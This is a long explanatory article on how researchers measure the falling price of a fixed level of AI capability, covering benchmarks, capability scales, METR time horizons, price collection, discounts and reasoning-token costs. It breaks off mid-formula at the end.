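# Measuring how fast a fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper

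## What it means for a fixed level of AI to get cheaper

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, mostly charge by use. The price of any given level of performance has dropped quickly since OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, and economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate the yearly rate of decline. To do that, they need a price index that holds capability constant, meaning a series that tracks the cost of getting the same quality of work, whichever model supplies it.

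In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in a newer OpenAI family, reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. These estimates come from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a longer study by the research group Epoch AI. They amount to a 725-fold fall, though the rounded prices given here would make it 750. The starting price is most likely for o3-mini, although Roodman and Bye call the model o3. The date they give is 31 January, when OpenAI (2025) released the smaller o3-mini, which scored 77 percent on the same exam at its highest effort setting. An Epoch AI table dates the full o3 to 16 April.

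### Tokens, list prices and benchmarks

Providers charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of one. An average word takes one to two tokens, by the estimate in *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024). Providers list prices per million tokens, usually with a higher rate for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text the customer sends. Luna's rates from 30 July 2026 were $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). At those rates, $0.0004 buys 2,000 input tokens or 333 output tokens, so Luna can have written at most a few hundred tokens per exam question. OpenAI had just cut the price by 80 percent, three weeks after introducing the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A price series for Luna that starts in mid-July therefore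 begins at five times the price of one that starts in August.

The amount of text in a token varies by company. The cloud consultancy DoiT counts about 1.88 tokens per English word for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and about 1.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5. In August 2026, Opus 5 listed at $25 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $30. If Sol splits text into tokens the way GPT-5 did, a million English words of output would cost about $47 from Opus 5 and $35 from Sol, so Opus 5 would be more expensive per word despite its lower price per token. Large customers may also pay less than list price through undisclosed discounts.

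Researchers judge whether two models perform at the same level by giving both the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They then treat a score, such as 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, as the capability level and track its price over time.

All of these prices are for inference, which means running a finished model. The developer pays once to train the model, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, on huge quantities of data, but inference costs money with every use. These repeated costs could make inference the heavier burden over time, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the dollar cost of reaching any given capability level falls rapidly, so a task that is expensive to run this year may not stay expensive.

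### Price indexes and the problem of quality

A price index shows the price of something relative to its price in a base period, for which statisticians usually set the index to 100. The official US index for computers, in FRED's *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)*, uses 2017 as its base year and is 41,957 for 1978. Read literally, a given amount of computer cost about 420 times as much in 1978 as in 2017.

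The factor of 420 is larger than any change in what people paid for a machine because statisticians corrected for quality, which is the hard part of the work. A price index is built from price relatives. A price relative is today's price of a product divided by its earlier price, and it works as long as the product stays the same. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) gives the example of a $1,200 desktop computer. In 2004, that money bought 1 gigabyte of memory, a 60-gigabyte hard drive and a 15-inch tube monitor. In 2010, it could buy 8 gigabytes of memory, a 700-gigabyte drive and a 21-inch flat screen. The price relative is exactly 1, so an index built on it would show no change.

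Official statistics made roughly that mistake for years. The US national accounts had no quality-adjusted computer prices until December 1985, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced an index it had developed with IBM, and that index held the price constant for years before 1969 (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021, *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*). The method of adjusting for quality also affects the estimate. For personal computers between 1989 and 1992, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, in *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, found that the simple average price fell 11 percent a year, but that prices fell 20 percent a year when they compared each model only with itself. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics cites a fall of 28 percent a year from the same economists' regressions of price on quality.

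The price of leading AI models can stay the same while the price of a fixed level of capability falls. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. In November 2024 OpenAI's leading model, o1, also cost $60 per million output tokens, though it could do far more. By then, according to Appenzeller, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandth of GPT-3's price. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, while the price at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, according to the main estimate in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026).

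### Five quantities under one name

People who say that AI is getting cheaper, or dearer, may have any of five quantities in mind, and these do not move together.

Providers post the price per token, and it is the easiest price to collect, but it doesn't account for how many tokens a job takes. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 of them to answer a question, while a new one costs $2 per million but reasons at length and needs 10,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the cost of the answer has doubled from one cent to two.

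Cost per task at a fixed level counts every token the model uses to reach a given standard of work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines it using a curve s(x), the score a model reaches when someone spends x on running it. The cost at a fixed level is the smallest x that brings the score up to a chosen target. Most benchmark reports instead fix the spending and compare the scores. For a model that sometimes fails, METR describes a version that divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of success. A five-cent attempt that works half the time costs ten cents per correct answer, if the retries are independent and someone can tell when an answer is right.

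The cost of running the best model available can rise even as a fixed level of capability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between April 2024 and November 2025, a fixed level of benchmark performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper a year, while the cost of running the top-scoring model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In the paper's example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but one more percentage point of performance takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

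Total spending is price times quantity, so it can rise while every price falls. The corporate spending platform Ramp tracks what American businesses pay. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Ramp's most AI-intensive firms, the top 1 percent, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, to about $7,200 a month. From the start of August to early September, OpenAI's average price fell 38 percent and Anthropic's 22 percent, which suggests that the top 1 percent were still buying more tokens, although the price figures also cover other customers and the comparison is rough. Ramp's average also doesn't track the price of a fixed level of capability, because a firm that switches to a simpler model pays less per token even if no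 model's price has changed. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the decline partly to price cuts and partly to this kind of switching.

The last quantity is the money or training compute needed to train a model to a given level. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The developer pays for this, not the people who download the finished model. Training cost can move in the opposite direction from the cost of running the model. Appenzeller observes that by late 2024 a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion from three years before, largely because developers had trained small models on far more data than researchers once thought optimal. A small model needs less computation for each token it generates, so spending more on training it makes later use cheaper.

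### Percentages, fold changes and log rates

Studies report the yearly fall in price in three forms. If a price starts the year at p₀ and ends it at p₁, the fold change is F = p₀/p₁ and the percentage fall is 100 × (1 − 1/F). The log rate is x = ln F, the natural logarithm of the fold change, so p₁ = p₀ × e⁻ˣ. With a log rate of 0.51, the price ends the year at e^(−0.51), or 60 percent, of where it began, which is a fall of 40 percent, or 1.7-fold. A thirteenfold fall leaves one thirteenth of the price, which is a fall of 92 percent and a log rate of 2.56.

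| Yearly rate from | Log rate | Fold change | Percentage fall | Price halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, each model compared only with itself | 0.07 | 1.07 | 7% | 10 years |
| Zhu, capability held constant | 0.51 | 1.7 | 40% | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 1.61 | 5 | 80% | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 2.30 | 10 | 90% | 3.6 months |
| Roodman and Bye | 2.56 | 13 | 92% | 3.2 months |

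Percentages mislead when prices fall fast. Falls of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent look similar but mean tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold falls. Percentage falls also can't be added over time. Roodman and Bye report a fall of 47 percent a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53 percent of the price, so a year leaves 0.53⁴, or 7.9 percent, which is a fall of about thirteenfold. Log rates can be added. A fall of 47 percent a quarter is a log rate of 0.635, and four times that is 2.54, the yearly figure up to rounding.

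In the opening example, the price fell 725-fold in a year and a half. The natural logarithm of 725 is 6.59, which works out to 4.39 a year, or about an eightyfold drop each year. This is far above the same study's thirteenfold average, so the example shows the trend at its steepest rather than its usual pace. Published estimates vary even more widely. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

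### Three users and their questions

A statistical agency wants to know how much of a change in AI spending across the whole market comes from a change in price at constant quality. It divides spending by a price index to get the real quantity of services. If spending stays flat while quality-adjusted prices fall 40 percent, the country gets 67 percent more AI for its money. An agency whose index shows a fall of only 7 percent would record an increase of only about 7 percent. This is a practical risk because the US consumer price index tracks software by comparing identical products over time, as Zhu notes.

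A buyer needs to know what it will cost to get a particular job done to the required standard, including failed attempts. Neither the market average nor the price per token on its own helps much with that. Roytburg reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said she would like to move business customers to paying only for completed work. If that happened, the cost per task would become the posted price.

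Someone assessing misuse risk asks when a capability that could do serious harm will cost less than a given attacker can afford. The relevant price is the lowest available anywhere, including the cost of running a model that anyone can download. The price series also starts abruptly, because new models often reach scores that, as METR notes, earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. After that, the time left depends on how fast the price falls. Suppose a dangerous task costs $1,000 on the first model able to do it. If the price falls thirteenfold a year, it reaches $1 in 2.7 years. If it falls 40 percent a year, that takes more than 13 years, and at 7 percent it takes about a century.

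## Choosing the level of capability to hold fixed

A price series at fixed capability needs a rule for which models are good enough to count. Researchers can require a minimum score on one benchmark, a minimum position on a scale built from many benchmarks, or success at a defined real-world task. The cheapest model that qualifies often only just qualifies, so a small change in the threshold can change which model's price enters the series.

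### A score on one benchmark

Roodman and Bye's 725-fold fall, measured at a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, follows a rule of the first kind. Anyone who has the questions can repeat the test and record the cost of each answer in the same run, and the result doesn't depend on a statistical model.

A benchmark only separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much stronger. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. According to the blog post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark with 1,000 questions can measure a narrow range of ability well if the questions are equally difficult, or a wide range noisily if their difficulty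 varies. The narrow kind is better for a price series that tracks a single level of capability, provided the benchmark's difficulty matches that level.

Even in the right range, noise can push a model's score over the threshold. On a 200-question test, a score near 75 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a model whose true score is 72 percent will reach 75 about one time in six. If dozens of cheap models are just below the threshold, at least one will probably reach it by chance.

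A benchmark is saturated when strong models score close to its ceiling, which can be below 100 percent because some answer keys contain errors. Zhu measures saturation by the share of leading models that score within a set margin of the ceiling. One benchmark in the data is saturated with a margin of 2 points, three with a margin of 5 and six with a margin of 10. A level in the middle of the range, such as 75 percent, is still usable on a saturated benchmark, because whether a small model reaches it doesn't depend on how many large models score 95. But if testers stop running the benchmark, new cheap models will have no score on it, and the series will need a replacement test.

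Contamination distorts the price series more directly. A model is contaminated if its training data included the test questions or close copies of them. A small, cheap model trained on the answers reaches the capability threshold early, so the series shows a price fall that users with new questions wouldn't get. The sign of contamination is that a benchmark works differently for models that could have trained on it. Zhu's preferred test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks that the study relies on most are older than nearly every model in the data, which leaves almost no earlier models to compare. A second test checks whether models of equal overall capability score differently depending on their release year. They did on six of the nine benchmarks where this test could be run. That is consistent with contamination but doesn't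 prove it, since models from different years differ in many ways besides their training data.

A score also depends on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model writes before it answers. Pairing o3-mini's high-effort score on GPQA Diamond with the smaller token count of a low-effort run would give a price at which nobody could buy that level of performance. Several scores for one model on the same test are a warning sign, and they occur in 357 of the 3,796 pairs of model and benchmark in Zhu's data. It also helps to know who ran the test, because a developer can choose a flattering set-up. Developers reported 40 percent of the scores on Zhu's ten key benchmarks, against 19 percent on the rest. Epoch AI lists like-for-like testing among the work still to do.

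### A position on a scale built from many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers every model or stays useful for the whole period, so a longer series needs a way to convert scores on one test into scores on another. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, provides one. Zhu's version is

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

The left side converts the score s, a proportion between 0 and 1, to logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), which can be any real number. A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes 1, 88 percent becomes 2 and 95 percent becomes 3. The 7 points from 88 to 95 percent therefore count as much as the 23 points from 50 to 73 percent.

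On the right side, θ is the model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The higher the discrimination, a, the more steeply the score rises with capability. The error term covers everything else that affects the score. Zhu estimates its standard deviation at 0.449, so an error one standard deviation above zero would raise an expected score of 50 percent to 61 percent.

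A computer estimates every θ, d and a together from the table of scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every θ and d, or if you double every θ and d and halve every a. Researchers therefore have to choose both arbitrarily. Zhu sets a = 1 and d = 0 for GPQA Diamond, and Ho and colleagues do the same for WinoGrande.

We can illustrate how shared benchmarks link old models to new ones with four invented models, an old test and a new test. We fix the old test at a = 1 and d = 0, ignore the error term, and round the logits to whole numbers.

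| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Capability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| D | not tested | 73% | 3 |

On the old test, a = 1 and d = 0, so a model's capability equals the logit of its score. This puts A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. B and C also took the new test, where their logits are −3 and −1. One extra unit of capability raised the logit by 2, so a = 2 on the new test. Substituting C's result gives −1 = 2(2 − d), so d = 2.5. Model D took only the new test and scored 73 percent, a logit of 1, so 1 = 2(θ − 2.5) and θ = 3. D would be expected to score 95 percent on the old test. A level fixed at θ = 2 corresponds to 88 percent on the old test or 27 percent on the new one, so the price series can continue after the old test is retired.

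The link is sensitive to the scores of the models that form it. If B had scored 10 percent on the new test instead of 5, the same steps would give a = 1.2, d = 2.8 and a capability of about 3.7 for D. The four models would stay in the same order, but the gap between C and D would grow from 1 unit to 1.7.

How much that matters depends on the index. The cheapest-route method follows the lowest cost at which any model reaches the level, so it requires only knowing which models reach it. A hedonic index comes from a regression of price on capability, so it also depends on how far apart the models' capability scores are. When Zhu drops the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models barely changes (the rank correlation is 0.998), but the estimated price fall gets smaller. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees Celsius do, so nobody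 can say how large an improvement was. That is a serious objection to a hedonic index but a much weaker one to the cheapest-route method, which needs only a scale that puts models in the right order.

Real tables of benchmark scores are mostly empty. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Zhu has 782 models and 64 benchmarks, and links the model generations through ten anchors. These are benchmarks that have at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and still separated the later models. The fit estimates the anchors first and holds them fixed while it places everything else. This stops new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in an anchor affects where every model is placed. Ho and colleagues warn that when few models do well on a new benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat part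 of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI used the method of Ho and colleagues to build a public scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. The ECI uses the same curve as Zhu but allows the amount of noise to differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a level of 150 means "as capable as GPT-5" by definition. Every other model has a 90 percent interval for its position relative to those two.

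An ECI value means little until it is converted into benchmark scores. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI, even though the two benchmarks are equally difficult. ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so going from 20 to 80 percent takes only 13 ECI points, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. A level stated as an ECI value is therefore easier to check on a steep benchmark near its midpoint.

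Small models are often the cheap ones, so they are the most likely to set the price in a price index, but their positions on the capability scale are the least certain. A model must have at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI value. Epoch AI's staff, discussing *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, said that they prioritise leading models and that "coverage for smaller models is spottier". Zhu finds the same pattern on a separate scale, where the typical standard error is 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth.

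### Success on a defined task

The most direct level to hold fixed is success at the job a buyer wants done, but few models have been tested on such jobs. Of Zhu's 782 models, only 11 had scores on GDPval and 12 on the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks built to measure paid work. Judging success can also require people. In METR's latest round of tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That level has no price yet because no model METR tested reached it, and other judges might set a different standard for usefulness.

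METR's time horizon is a compromise that defines the level by the length of a task. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. METR has skilled professionals attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

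logit(p) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. This is the scale model again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50 percent horizon is the t at which p is one half, so log₂(t) = α/β. If α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model's 80 percent horizon is only about 24 minutes, so a level stated as "one-hour tasks" is incomplete without the success rate.

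Even when a capability level includes a success rate, it can mislead a buyer who plans to retry failed tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find a similar pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. Dividing the cost of one attempt by the average success rate therefore underestimates the cost of tasks the model always fails, because retrying won't complete them.

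Human task time is an easy unit to understand, but equal multiples of it are not equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimate how hard each task is for AI and find that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A level within the 2-to-30-minute range is a poor choice, because a small difference in ability there changes a model's horizon a lot.

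Horizons also shift when METR changes the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121. If the fixed level is two hours, o3 qualifies only on the new suite, so its price enters the series even though neither the model nor its price has changed. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also has some effect. When METR moved the original tasks to new software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse.

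Human task times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for such errors. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A price series depends on the absolute horizon, which is the less robust of the two. If the error is the same for every model, the series still follows one fixed level, but the stated horizon is wrong. If the error differs between short and long tasks, the level is no longer fixed.

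As METR's task suite saturates, the intervals around its time-horizon estimates become very wide. Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. In May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and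 the best models now finish work that takes a person about a week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored by computer, unlike most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80 percent success with those OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work, and finds that the benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, but METR also finds that models do worse on messier tasks and under stricter grading. The price of a "one-hour" level therefore applies to one hour of tidy, checkable software work.

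### Whether one number is enough

ECI and the time horizon mostly agree. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, while the median R² for predictions from a single benchmark was 0.62. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, which is between METR's old estimate of 138 and its new one of 214. Zhu's scale and ECI have 504 models in common, and their rankings of those models have a correlation of 0.930.

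Agreement of that kind is easy to get when the models range from very weak to very strong. A harder test is to predict each score from the model's single number and check whether the errors are random, as they would be if one number were enough. Ho and colleagues found a pattern in the errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Zhu could not determine whether capability has one dimension or several because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks. Within five benchmarks that had results for individual questions, separate rankings of the models had a median correlation of 0.728 with the general scale, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098.

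So a single score can rank models that are far apart in capability, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models can do a particular job. This is a problem for a price series because the series depends on whether models near the threshold count as meeting it. A statistical agency that tracks the whole market can accept some errors in both directions, but a buyer of coding work would do better with a coding benchmark or Epoch AI's separate ECI for software engineering.

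### Levels for dangerous capabilities

This unevenness is a bigger problem for someone assessing misuse, because an ECI value combines dozens of tests and can rise with no change in the one skill an attacker lacks. A developer could also train a small model on that skill while barely changing its general score. A series defined by general capability would then omit the model that made the dangerous skill cheap. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks but not biology or chemistry, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Reaching a one-hour horizon in software is therefore little evidence that a model can do an hour of laboratory planning.

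The required success rate also depends on the use. A business may need a task to work nearly every time, especially if failures are costly or hard to notice. An attacker who can retry undetected and recognise success may need it to work only once. At a 5 percent chance per attempt, 60 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, though METR's data suggest that attempts are far from independent. Work with many steps requires a higher success rate on each step. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole job only 35 percent of the time, so a level based on a test of single steps would be too low for the whole job.

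A model that refuses a request scores zero on it even if it could have done the task, and someone who downloads the model may be able to train the refusals away. To assess misuse, testers should therefore measure what a model can do with refusals removed and with the best tools an attacker could plausibly assemble. Scores meant for ordinary buyers should come from the product as sold.

### Stating a level so that others can re-measure it

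"GPT-5 level" or "75 percent on GPQA Diamond" leaves too much open. A second team would need to know:

- the benchmark, scale or task suite, with its version and date. For a scale, add the benchmarks or models that fix its zero and unit. For a time horizon, add where the human times came from.
- the threshold, and whether a model passes on its central estimate or only when its whole interval is above the line.
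- the success rate, the number of attempts, and who or what decides that an attempt worked.
- the prompt, tools, reasoning effort and limits on tokens and time, with the cost taken from the same runs.
- who ran the test, and whether the model could refuse.
- when the questions became public, and what any check for contamination found.
- how many leading models are near the ceiling, and how many cheap models have no score.
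- a few named models just above and just below the line, which the second team can run first to see whether its set-up gives the same answer.

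## Collecting prices and the cost of a completed task

Once researchers have fixed a level of capability, they need each qualifying model's list price at each date and the number of tokens it used to complete a task. Most price histories include only the list price.

### Whose price to record

One model can have several prices on the same day. Zhu found a model that had three at its release: the developer's discounted launch rate, the developer's ordinary price as a comparison site recorded it, and the price resellers charged. An index that uses the developer's price one month and a reseller's the next will show a change even if neither has changed its price. Zhu therefore uses the same sales channel for each provider throughout.

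That suits a statistical agency, but someone assessing misuse wants the lowest price anywhere and has to check that the cheap version works as well as the others. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) warns that both price and performance can differ between companies hosting the same model, and suggests treating each combination of model and host as a separate product.

Past prices are harder to find because providers overwrite their price pages. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* uses current prices for old models, on the grounds that developers rarely reprice them. This shortcut is usually harmless, but it would miss OpenAI's July 2026 price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna.

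The alternative is the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Many price tables appear only when a browser runs the page's code, so the archived text contains no prices. The saved page often still holds the data behind the table, and Zhu recovered 13,829 prices from this data that were not in any visible text. For 11 providers' own pages, Zhu found a price in only 177 of 517 provider-months, and the archive had no copy for 281. Zhu left the gaps empty instead of estimating the missing prices. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and all were correct, but none came from the archive, where mistakes are more likely.

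A change of source can look like a change in price. August 2026 was the only month for which Zhu read live pages instead of archived ones. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. Yet 203 models had a price in both months, and their median change was zero. Including August would have raised the estimated yearly fall from 40 to 52 percent, so Zhu ended the series in July. If most listings are replaced in a month but models present in both months keep their prices, that is a good sign of this error.

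### Blending input and output prices

An index has to combine a model's input and output prices into one number. A common choice, which Zhu also makes, is three parts input to one part output:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

The ratio of input to output tokens can change which model looks cheaper. In the prices Erol and colleagues collected, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, cost $3.50 per million tokens of either kind from the host they used. At a 3:1 ratio, GPT-4o averages $4.38 per million tokens, more than Llama's $3.50. At 10:1, GPT-4o averages $3.18, which is less than Llama.

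The choice of input-to-output ratio matters less for the market as a whole. Zhu's yearly log rate is about 0.44 at 1:1, 0.5 at 3:1 and 0.57 at 10:1, a small spread compared with the study's other uncertainties. For a particular job, a fixed ratio is only a substitute for actual token counts. A model that reasons at length about a short exam question produces far more tokens than it takes in, the reverse of 3:1. When the input and output token counts are available, it is better to multiply each by its own price.

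### Discounts and subsidies

List prices also leave out most discounts. With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of text that a customer sends repeatedly, and charges less for that text the next time. This lowers the cost of running agents in particular, because they resend a growing history at every step. A job in which an agent reads a million tokens at $3 per million and writes 50,000 at $15 per million costs $3.75 at list price. If the provider has cached 90 percent of the input and charges a tenth of the usual rate for it, the job costs $1.32. Providers also charge less for batch jobs, where the customer agrees to wait, and they negotiate private rates with large customers.

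A constant discount lowers the price series without changing how fast it falls, but a growing discount makes it fall faster. If buyers paid 10 percent below list on average at the start of a year and 40 percent below at the end, the price they paid fell by an extra third, or 0.41 in logs. That is nearly as much as the yearly fall of 0.51 that Zhu estimates from list prices. Shrinking discounts would make the price fall more slowly, and Zhu could not tell from public records whether discounts grew or shrank.

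The same reasoning applies to the objection that investors subsidise AI prices. Companies may sell below cost to win customers, and Zhu accepts that list prices may be far from cost but doesn't estimate the gap. If a provider always charges half its costs, the subsidy doesn't distort the rate of decline. But if it goes from covering its costs to charging half of them, its price halves with no gain in efficiency, and may double again when the subsidy ends.

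Subsidies are a minor problem for an index of what buyers pay, because buyers do pay the subsidised price. They are a more serious problem for anyone projecting prices years ahead. Even then, a subsidy can plausibly explain one twofold or threefold fall, but not several tenfold falls in a row. To produce those through subsidy alone, the company would have to charge a tenth of its costs, then a hundredth, then a thousandth.

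Open models offer a partial check on the effect of subsidies. Several companies can host the same open model, and those with no model of their own to promote have less reason to sell at a loss. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* finds that prices for open models have fallen considerably more slowly than prices across all models. Subsidies could be one reason, but open and closed models differ in many other ways.

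### Running a model on one's own hardware

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine pays no list price. Their cost per million tokens is the hourly cost of the machine divided by the millions of tokens it produces in an hour. As an invented example, a $30,000 machine that lasts three years and uses 15 cents of electricity an hour costs $1.29 an hour. At 1,000 tokens a second, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 36 cents.

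That assumes the machine runs day and night. If its owner uses it a tenth of the time, the cost rises to about $3.20 per million tokens, because the machine loses value even when idle. A hosting company can share one machine among many customers, so its price is often a better estimate of what a light user would pay. But someone who already owns a suitable machine pays little beyond the electricity, about 4 cents per million tokens here. An estimate of the cheapest possible misuse should therefore include both figures and how heavily the machine is used.

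### Why price per token misleads when models reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI bills the tokens in these steps at the output rate (*Exstill*, 2026). *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that these tokens account for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost in benchmark runs with reasoning switched on.

The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the same seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1 and on GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step before answering. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million. Each o1 output token also cost six times as much, so o1's total output cost was nearly 50 times GPT-4o's.

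The price per token of reasoning models then dropped sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that it fell from 83 times the price of other models to about half their price in two quarters, and attributes the change to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Relative to other models, the price per token fell by more than 99 percent, but the price per answer fell less if reasoning models still needed several times as many tokens.

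Cost per task is the price per token times the number of tokens. In the earlier example, the new model's tokens cost a fifth as much as its predecessor's, but it needed ten times as many, so an answer cost two cents instead of one. In natural logs, the change in price contributes −1.61 and the change in token count +2.30, for a total of +0.69, which is a doubling.

A token price series can also show a rise when the cost of a completed task has fallen. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Denain compares two models that scored roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million. The token count fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, so GPT-5.2's tokens must have been nearly three times as expensive.

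A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range Denain gives for the general trend. This figure comes from one comparison at one score. Denain warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the fall may be smaller for other work. Denain gives little weight to Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier series of prices per token, partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

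### Cost per success

Models also fail, and someone has to pay for the failures. Erol and colleagues account for this in the same way as METR:

cost per success = C / R

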